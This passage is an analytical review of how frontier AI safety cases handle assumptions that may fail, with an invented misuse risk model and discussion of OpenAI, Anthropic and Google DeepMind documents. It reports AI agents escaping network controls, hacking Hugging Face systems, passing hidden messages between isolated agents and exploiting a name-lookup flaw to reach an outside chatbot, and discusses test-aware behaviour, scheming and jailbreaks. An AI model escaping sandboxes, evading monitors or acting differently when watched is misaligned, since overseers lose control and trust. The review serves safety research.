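# Robustness to Assumption Failure in AI Safety Cases

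## What is a safety case, and what does it take for granted?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and petrochemical works, and AI companies and governments have begun to adapt them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Every safety case makes some assumptions without proving them. Many of these could be false without doing the argument much damage. A *key assumption* is one whose failure could overturn the conclusion, and robustness to assumption failure is how far the key assumptions can be wrong before the conclusion fails. An argument can lack this robustness even if its assumptions are likely to be right. For example, a developer may have good grounds for an estimate and still reach a conclusion that no longer holds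 if the estimate is off by a tenth.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport long meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases moved the burden of proof to the developer, so reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, whose definition the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes, requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case for one particular use of the system in one particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a defensible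 argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Both definitions tie safety to a setting, so a model that is safe enough on a company's own servers may not be once anyone can download it.

### The parts, on a small example

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free online account. They do not vouch for its soundness, but it illustrates the parts of a safety case.

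The top-level *claim* is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The *context* is the system and how people use it. They reach the model only through the company's interface, and an AI assistant monitors their activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The *argument* links the claim to things that someone can check. The sketch uses an "inability" argument, which is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. This is broken down into a list of dangerous capabilities, each with a red line that the model does not cross. The *evidence* is test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack the system to find its weaknesses) and a record of how experts chose the red lines.

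The argument also needs *assumptions*, which the evidence does not settle. The chatbot will improve after release, because people will find better prompts and build better tools around it. The sketch includes a buffer for one year of such improvement and for some further training, and requires a new safety case once the buffer is used up. It assumes that the forecast behind the buffer is about right and that somebody will notice when the buffer runs out.

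Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of the case, alongside the description of the deployment, and ask reviewers to judge whether they are reasonable. This helps readers who want to know when a case expires. It also makes it easy to state an assumption without examining it further, because reviewers can simply answer yes or no, and the format doesn't require an estimate of how far the assumption is from failing.

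Safety cases depend more on their assumptions as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected that once systems cross the red lines, developers would replace inability arguments with arguments that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities for harm. Developers can test what a model is able to do, but it is harder to establish in advance how well a safeguard will withstand attackers who keep adapting.

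### Who wants safety cases, and who writes them

Writing out a safety case helps a developer find gaps in the argument and see which conclusions fail if a safeguard stops working. It also helps people who disagree find the step they disagree about. Safety cases appeal to governments because regulators know less about frontier systems than the companies that build them, and any detailed rule regulators write may soon be out of date. A safety case instead leaves the developer to choose its methods and justify them. Nuclear and rail regulators already approve safety cases before they grant a license. However, review depends on judgment, and critics have long warned that a well-made document can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

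AI developers have only recently begun to adopt safety cases. In 2024, AISI cited two companies that had included them in their plans. Anthropic planned them for a tier of more capable models, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one level of mitigation. AISI thought at the time that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, because it would have to assume the results of experiments that had not yet been done.

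OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does well). The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Still, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines require a second team member to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and they let each senior reviewer veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. That rule works only if someone knows which failures would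 invalidate the case and how large they would have to be.

In late September, OpenAI was still implementing these training guidelines and working on a framework to codify them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published November 18, describes how the company's precautions change as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that a safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each step, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

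Anthropic's main document, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), has a similar structure. It presents its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims. Outsiders have begun to check such arguments, within limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the research organization METR. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

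Legal pressure so far has pushed companies toward tasks related to making a safety case. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that the Code explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

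### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort the assumptions in an AI safety case by how each could be wrong.

Some assumptions concern *the size of a quantity*. A developer who relies on a model's refusals assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests. The true share may be higher or lower than the best available value, the *nominal estimate*, and the deviation is the numerical difference between them. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track the actual success rate of such a safeguard after release, which amounts to measuring the deviation while the system is in use.

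Other assumptions concern *whether test evidence carries over to real use*. Safety claims are often about events that nobody can test directly, so the argument relies on a related, testable claim instead, which Touzet and colleagues discuss as "substitution". This can fail for AI when a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and OpenAI tells training teams in its guidelines to track it. Running ten times as many tests of the same sort would reduce the statistical error but not the difference between how the model behaves in tests and in real use.

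A case can also be wrong about *the form of the argument*. If a developer closes off every route to harm on a list, the conclusion follows only if the list is complete. Anthropic states this assumption as a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the danger of an incomplete list. According to 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's own report, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to bring in software packages. They also left files there as messages between agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Even a careful estimate of the strength of the other barriers would not have accounted for this route.

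Assumptions about carry-over and about form are both *structural assumptions*. They concern the shape of the argument or model, and an error in them does not appear as a wrong value for a known parameter.

Finally, a safety case written today covers the coming months, so it makes assumptions about *future conduct*, above all that the developer will respond in time. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in the configuration of the environment's name-lookup system and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes after that. The job stopped two and a half hours later. A safety case would have been right to assume quick detection but wrong to assume a quick stop. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds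 of an order, and its research jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. But the 35 seconds start when the order is given, so where a person must give it, a safety case still has to assume how long that person will take.

These kinds of assumption overlap. A figure for how often attackers get past a safeguard is a quantity, but it usually comes from red-teamers, and it stays accurate only while the developer keeps fixing the vulnerabilities that people find. Safety engineers have ways of handling all four kinds, including the search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Methods that calculate a margin can start only from the first kind, and they also need something that the safety case does not supply.

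### Why the numbers need a risk model

They need a *risk model*, a calculation that turns estimates of several quantities into an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues divide the work into two tasks that belong together: laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating how likely and severe each path is.

A risk model and a safety case both break a large question into smaller ones. A risk model breaks it into a sequence of events: someone attempts an attack, the safeguards fail, the attack succeeds. A safety case breaks it into reasons for a conclusion, and its author looks for the least evidence that would credibly support that conclusion. Touzet and colleagues argue that even a flawless safety case would therefore leave much of the range of possible failures unexamined. They draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that a persuasive argument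 for safety can hide failure scenarios nobody has considered, and who thought authors would do better to try to show that their system is unsafe. This objection has force against a safety case that stands alone, but less against one that uses a risk model as evidence, as Touzet and colleagues recommend.

This difference is decisive for calculation. A risk model has inputs and an output, so an analyst can raise one input, hold the others fixed and see how the output changes, but a tree of claims has no comparable inputs to vary. Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims, but these give a degree of confidence in the argument, not the level of risk. Capability scores can't replace a risk model either. Touzet and colleagues point out that a score is an input that measures a source of danger but not who would exploit it, against what target or with what result.

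Published risk models for AI are still simple. One formula that Touzet and colleagues cite multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Experts often supply the figures for such formulas. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly hard tasks that a language model could solve. For each task, the researchers asked how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack.

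### A worked example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. It multiplies its terms, like the formula above, and is small enough to check by hand.

A company offers an AI assistant that could help people carry out a serious kind of attack. Safeguards block most attempts to use it that way. The company's safety case claims that the assistant adds fewer than 0.08 successful attacks a year to those that would happen without it. That figure is the *limit*, the level of risk the system is supposed to stay below.

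| Symbol | Meaning | Nominal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N | Serious misuse attempts per year | 10 |
| f | Share of attempts that evade the safeguards | 0.05 |
| u | Increase in an attempt's chance of success once it has evaded them | 0.02 |
| R = N·u·f | Added successful attacks per year | 0.01 |

Ten attempts a year, of which one in twenty evades the safeguards, make half an evasion a year, or one every two years. Each evasion raises the attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, say from 5% to 7%. So

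R = 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or one added success per century on average, against a limit of one every twelve and a half years. R is an expected number of attacks. At values this small it is close to a probability: if attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least one added success in a year is about 1% at the nominal estimates and about 7.7% at the limit.

All four kinds of assumption are present here. The 
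company assumes values for three quantities, N, u and f. It would probably measure f with red-teamers and u in a trial with volunteers, and it assumes that both results carry over to real attackers. Attackers who evade the safeguards may be more skilled than the volunteers and get more, or less, out of the assistant. The formula has no term for an attacker who steals the model and runs it without safeguards, so its form assumes that this does not happen. Finally, f stays at 0.05 only if the company repairs new weaknesses before many people exploit them.

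The estimate is one-eighth of the limit. Whether that margin is wide depends on how accurate N, u and f are, and a company in this position would have little data behind any of them. All three could be too low. If the formula is right, how wrong can they be before R reaches 0.08?

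## How do safety engineers deal with assumptions that may be wrong?

Safety engineers write an assumption down, look for reasons it might be false, and then either address each reason or openly decide to accept it. They rarely reduce the doubt to a number. When the assumption is a quantity, they also choose a cautious value and check how much the result changes as they vary it. These methods are good at revealing doubts but less good at showing how wrong an assumption could be before the conclusion fails.

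### From assumption to claim

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), says that estimates of the risk to people on a site often depend on assumptions about shifts and how long people spend in each place. It says operators should state these assumptions in the analysis and build them into their formal controls, so that the calculated risk takes account of their possible failure. For example, if an estimate assumes that nobody spends more than an hour a day in a certain room, the site needs a rule that limits people to an hour a day there.

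When no rule can enforce an assumption, a safety case's author has to defend it, and one way is to state it as a claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, do this in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of that, and the system goes offline within one more day. These limits add up to seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. An author could easily take that for granted, but Barrett and colleagues write it out as a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the smaller claims to support the main one, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

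Barrett and colleagues support the last stage with a successful test of the emergency procedure and a side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. The side-claim makes explicit the assumption that test evidence carries over to real use, so they must also give evidence for it. Engineers do not go this far with every assumption. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI, whose method Barrett and colleagues follow, also let experts estimate how likely an assumption is to be true. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that an estimate built from analysis, data and judgment may deserve its own argument.

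### The search for defeaters

Once the claims are written down, reviewers look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which can be illustrated with the worked example's assumption that 5% of misuse attempts evade the safeguards. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as logs in which 12% of attempts got through. An *undermining* defeater is a problem with the evidence, such as a red-team exercise that lasted only two days. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The red-team result may be accurate for people working alone, while real attackers share the prompts that work.

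Developers are badly placed to find mistaken assumptions because they set out to show that their system is safe. Barrett and colleagues accept this bias and counter it with an opposing one, as a court does by hearing both prosecution and defense. The development team first looks for flaws in its own argument, for instance by supposing that the safety case has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. Colleagues outside the team then do the same, followed by outside reviewers, and the team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defense system. A participant partly credited the discovery to the reviewers' lack of any strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe.

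Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely such doubts, called defeaters, are to be right. They gave eight defeaters from a published template for cyber safety cases to a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each playing an expert in some field. The copies estimated probabilities, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their estimates, for up to five rounds. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of being right. The exception, at 19%, was that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. The estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise, which they count in the method's favor, but copies of one model can agree and still be wrong. The panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 general questions, which is weak evidence about its accuracy on questions as specialized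 as these. High estimates are also unsurprising for an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove most of the doubts.

If the team refutes a defeater, the claim stands. If they confirm it, they have to change the argument or the system. They can also accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*, provided somebody assesses the risk and agrees to bear it. Until the team does one of these, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion.

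Accepting a doubt can be hard to justify for AI. For example, monitoring may take longer than a day to notice a new kind of attack. Before accepting this doubt, someone must estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do in the extra time. But the developer relied on monitoring because nobody could predict what a new kind of attack would look like. Barrett and colleagues don't fully solve this problem, but they suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after something has gone wrong.

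### Assurance 2.0 and "indefeasible" confidence

This treatment of defeaters comes from Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby set out in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. They had seen conventional safety cases struggle with autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. They require a finished argument to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Because sensors fail and evidence is rarely conclusive, this standard allows some uncertainty, and reviewers set a threshold for how much they will tolerate.

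An author who wants to meet the standard first has to make the logic tight. The claims that support a step, together with its side-claim, should guarantee the claim above. Reviewers then weigh each piece of evidence by how much it adds. One measure they use is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

which compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false. Imagine that a well-behaved model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and that a badly behaved model, which recognizes the test and hides its behavior, passes 95% of the time. The ratio is 1.04 and its logarithm is close to zero, so a pass is almost worthless as evidence that the model is well behaved.

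The standard does not require a numerical margin, but a margin would make the standard easier to apply. In the worked example, f is the share of attempts that evade the safeguards. If the other two estimates stay fixed, R reaches the limit of 0.08 when f reaches 0.40, which is the *breaking point* of f. Reviewers could then ask whether any credible information might show that 40% of attempts evade the safeguards, which is a more definite question than whether the estimate of 5% is sound.

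Engineers are a long way from having indefeasible confidence in frontier AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that red-teaming, random testing and similar methods give very low confidence, and that developers have to rely on them because nobody understands in detail how the models work. Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting the model inside a larger system with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe behavior.

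They also report no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the manufacturer had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, the worst errors will be in structural assumptions about which dangers exist.

### Simplifications that are true enough

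Safety cases contain some statements that everyone involved knows are false. For example, a risk model may treat all attackers as equally skilled. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes that safety case authors search for such simplifications, list them and argue that each is true enough for the decision at hand. The paper calls them "felicitous falsehoods", drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding. Unlike an ordinary assumption, which may turn out to be true, a felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate because leaving out some detail makes the important structure easier to see.

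The safety case's author defends each simplification in a side-claim. The person who decides on deployment keeps a register of what they do not understand, noting how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. Gaps that the decision does not depend on are harmless. For the others, the decision-maker has to learn more, find good grounds to trust someone else's understanding, or hold off on deployment.

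The formula R = N·u·f can show what "true enough" might mean in practice. It uses one evasion rate and one increase in success for everybody. Now let half of the ten attempts come from skilled attackers, who evade the safeguards 9% of the time and gain three percentage points from the assistant, and half from unskilled ones, who evade them 1% of the time and gain one point. The averages are still 5% and two points, but

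R = 5 × 0.09 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.014,

which is 40% more than the nominal 0.01. With a limit of 0.08 the simplification does no harm. With a limit of 0.012 it would hide a failure. So nobody can judge whether a simplification is true enough without some idea of how much error the conclusion can absorb.

The proposal's designers have tested it only lightly. They applied it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They rated the search for felicitous falsehoods among the most valuable additions to current practice, but they did not try out the tests of understanding they devised for decision-makers.

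### Can reviewers put a number on their confidence?

Safety engineers often don't put a number on their confidence in a safety argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a common approach in which engineers work on the defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) until they judge them no longer significant, and may then record their confidence as "adequate". Engineers who do want a number usually mean the probability that the argument's conclusion is true.

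Barrett and colleagues calculated this for the claim that the developer can take its system offline within seven days. The argument has seven parts: the evidence for each of the three stages, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. If the parts are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences. With the same confidence p in each part,

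p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

Reviewers who want to be 95% confident in the claim must therefore be about 99.3% confident in every part of it, and the claim is only a small part of a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident, especially about forecasts such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three stages, the product was about 20%.

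A second method adds up the doubts about each part. Seven doubts of about 0.7% add up to 5%, which is nearly the same answer. This method works even if the parts are not independent, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues list independence as a premise of both methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby apply the sum to correlated claims as well. If confidence in each part is 99.3%, confidence in the conclusion is at least about 95%, and it could be as high as 99.3% if the parts either all hold or all fail.

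The premise that the conclusion needs every part matters more. It lowers the score of a more thorough author, who spells out more claims, and it misrepresents arguments in which one piece of evidence backs up another. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, and their replacement has a different formula for each kind of argument. If two independent kinds of test support the same claim and leave doubts of 5% and 10%, the doubts multiply to 0.5% and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the claims cover separate hazards, confidence is an average, weighted by how much each hazard contributes to the risk. They still consider the older methods appropriate for some arguments, and discuss the seven-day claim in that context. The older arithmetic suits that claim fairly well, since one slow stage can cause a missed deadline.

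Others doubt that any of these numbers can be trusted. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined 12 proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count, and knew of little evidence that any technique would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study, and some techniques could also produce implausible answers. Practitioners tend to agree. In a study described by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

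Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they assign numbers only to arguments that have already passed the checks on logic and evidence, and that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not work against their new method. They also point out that words can mislead, as when American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers have done harm too. Managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on risk estimates that ignored the chance of catastrophe, while their engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

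A method that survives the counterexamples still needs the experiments that Graydon and Holloway found missing. For now, the figures are more useful for finding the weak parts of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, similarly recommends that assessors use probabilistic doubt to keep track of weak parts, not to make the overall decision.

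Even a reliable confidence figure would not be a margin, because it doesn't measure how far off an assumption could be. For example, reviewers might be 60% confident that monitoring detects a new kind of attack within a day. That figure could be the same whether being wrong meant that detection took two days, which faster work at a later stage could make up for, or two months.

### Conservative values, sensitivity studies and physical margins

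Nuclear engineers come closer to measuring a distance to failure. ONR expects operators to offset uncertainty and optimism with conservative assumptions, which are deliberately pessimistic. The company in the worked example might raise each of its three estimates by half, to 15 attempts, a 7.5% evasion rate and an increase of three percentage points. Then

R = 15 × 0.075 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034,

which is still well below 0.08. The conclusion therefore survives errors of this size in all three estimates at once. But the company chose the figure of one half, and a reader needs to know why it did not choose more.

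Pessimistic assumptions also compound when a model multiplies its inputs. Raising three inputs by half makes R 3.4 times as large, and raising all ten inputs by half in a ten-input model would make the result 58 times as large. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, warns in its guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* that analysts who combine conservative inputs can easily get a ridiculous result without knowing it. For this reason, ONR suggests that operators consider their conservative assumptions together. It also prefers operators to use best estimates, where they can, for the figures it compares with its own risk levels. One of these levels is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that radiation from an accident kills a given person, above which ONR regards the risk as unacceptable.

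In a sensitivity study of the worked example, an analyst might double f and find that R doubles to 0.02. The Nuclear Institute recommends such studies, and recommends that authors label their optimistic and conservative assumptions. Sensitivity studies can deal with some structural assumptions too. Hirschberg and Knochenhauer, in *The role of sensitivity analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, divide the uncertainties in nuclear risk studies into parameters, modeling and completeness (whether the study has left something out). They note that analysts cannot learn the effect of some modeling choices by varying the parameters, and should study the different options instead. For the AI assistant, this could mean building a second model in which someone steals the system and runs it without safeguards.

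A typical sensitivity study tries a few chosen changes. For example, an analyst might double f and find that the conclusion still holds, without learning that it would fail at eight times the nominal estimate.

In 2011 a tsunami higher than the defenses of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant knocked out its power and cooling. In the stress tests that followed, European regulators asked how far conditions at each plant could go beyond its *design basis*, the worst conditions its designers had to provide for, before a sudden loss of safety. Engineers call this point a cliff edge. It might be a height of floodwater or a number of hours without electricity.

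Operators can calculate these margins because they know how high the pumps stand and how fast the fuel heats up. An AI developer has no comparable theory of how its safeguards will perform against new attackers. Even if it measured f every month, it might have little idea what would push f to 0.40.

Physical margins also shrink. ONR's draft requires operators to review a plant's safety case periodically, revisiting the original design assumptions and checking that margins are still adequate. It gives the example of climate change, which may make once very unlikely flooding more likely. An AI developer would need to do these reviews much more often, because new ways around a safeguard can spread in days.

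Conventional practice therefore produces well-documented reasons for doubt and, for some physical hazards, a safety margin, but it seldom measures how wrong each assumption could be before the argument fails. Assurance 2.0 allows for something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a "chain of confidence", in which analysts model how wrong they might be and what the effect would be, then do the same for that estimate. But they give the idea only one sentence and leave it out of their two-page summary of the method.

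### Do AI safety cases use these methods?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. Engineers in other industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing the final tests is only one part of the argument.

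Safety engineers would add standard tools such as a hazard log, which is a running record of dangers and what the developer has done about each, and a named "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, the risk owner must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

The criticism matters because advocates of AI safety cases appeal to the record of safety cases in other industries. If AI developers do something quite different under the same name, that record is little reason to trust them. Also, a developer who starts the safety case after training may never write down the assumptions that the training team took for granted.

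Some of these complaints have at least partial answers. Feakins and colleagues object that one published template supports a claim about new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no connecting argument. Barrett and colleagues had already expanded that claim, and their expansion includes the seven-day argument with its side-claims and defeaters. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs also partly answer the complaint about timing.

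It is also unclear how much of the older practice AI developers can use. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems this unpredictable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional process is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the developer does not know where customers will use them. Developers should still keep a hazard log and name a risk owner. In the worked example, the log would list the risk that more than 5% of attempts evade the safeguards, who is responsible for checking, and what they have done so far, but it would not normally include the fact that the conclusion fails if the rate reaches 40%.

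## What do frontier AI safety cases say about their own margins?

AI safety cases usually state their assumptions and are often meant to err on the side of caution, but they seldom include a calculation of how wrong an assumption could be before the conclusion fails. One hypothetical case includes this calculation for the time a developer has to respond after its safeguards collapse. Other cases lack something the calculation needs, such as a defined limit or a nominal estimate.

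### Three months to respond

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the worked example. An imaginary developer has an assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model lacks the ability. It argues instead that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, bans suspicious users, and updates the system daily against newly found *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.

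The developer first measures how long these safeguards delay an attacker. Paid red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each one gets in a given time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time on.

An *uplift model* then converts the lost time into risk. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

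R = a · D · ∫ p(t) g(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The function g(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, so the integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for the assistant with its safeguards and subtracts R for a world without the assistant. The difference is the *uplift*, the risk that the assistant adds. (For the world without the assistant, the formula as printed uses the success curve of an assistant with no safeguards. This looks like a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive, and Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that world.)

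Safeguards enter the model only as a delay:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafe(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests, Q is how many an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get them past the safeguards. For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If each answer costs an extra half-day of jailbreaking, the same progress takes 60 days. The attacker's chance of success on day 60 is then what it would have been on day 30, and many attackers will have given up by then.

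The model depends on six assumptions. The right-hand column gives an error in each that would make the true risk higher than calculated.

| Assumption | Error that would hide risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Some attacks are faster |
| A fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spread | Attempts increase or come in waves |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share methods that work |
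| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also encourages more people to try |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They find a route that the safeguards cover badly |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | A good jailbreak makes extra requests worthwhile |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. For instance, it can set the number of requests per day to the most that an attacker could use at any stage. They rely on expert assessment to show that the assumptions and parameters are conservative. From this, a reader can learn which way each assumption is likely to be wrong, but not how much margin remains if the experts have misjudged it.

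They treat the step from tests to real use in a similar way. The developer hires a red team with credentials in breaking safeguards, pays its members large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, so the team should do better than novices. But after release, far more people will look for jailbreaks than any red team could include, and some will publish what they find. The red team therefore keeps working while the assistant is in use and searches social media and black markets for new methods.

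The response-time figure comes from a worst-case simulation in which attackers start at random times and somebody then releases a universal jailbreak, which makes the assistant as helpful to attackers as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises as attempts already underway speed up, and it passes the threshold three months after the release. The developer's policy is to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so its response could take three times as long as planned before the conclusion failed.

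This is a real margin, with a nominal estimate of one month and a breaking point of three, but both numbers are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary. In the safety case, the month begins when the developer identifies the risk, but a footnote also includes the time it takes to notice. If the month begins at identification, the developer has one month to respond to a jailbreak and two to discover it, though people who sell jailbreaks have good reason to keep them secret for that long.

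The three months also depend on the other estimates. Suppose risk rose in a straight line from zero after the collapse. If the true number of attempts were three times the estimate, risk would pass the threshold after one month, leaving no margin. If the estimate were too low by a third, risk would pass it after two months. A threefold error is plausible because the crime is so rare that there is little data on it. The simulation also assumes that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try.

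Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution with the results when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. A developer therefore first has to find out how sensitive its case is. They also worry that overly conservative evaluations will raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason, so a developer can't easily solve the problem by choosing ever more conservative values. They leave open how to handle attacks that take only days, for which a one-month response would come too late even if the other estimates were accurate.

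The safety cases also claim that the safeguards will stay in place, but that claim rests mainly on the developer's commitments. A recent failure at Anthropic shows why it should have its own margin. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report.

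The worked example can show how much a lapse like this would matter. If a share s of misuse attempts reaches the model through an unprotected channel, and all of these get through, then the overall evasion rate is

f = 0.05 × (1 − s) + s.

This reaches the breaking point of 0.40 when s is about 0.37, so the conclusion would hold unless more than about 37% of all attempts came through the unprotected channel. That is unlikely if only contractors can use the channel, but much more likely if attackers learn about the gap and look for a way in.

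### Severe harm without a threshold

In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and have basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. Second, tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

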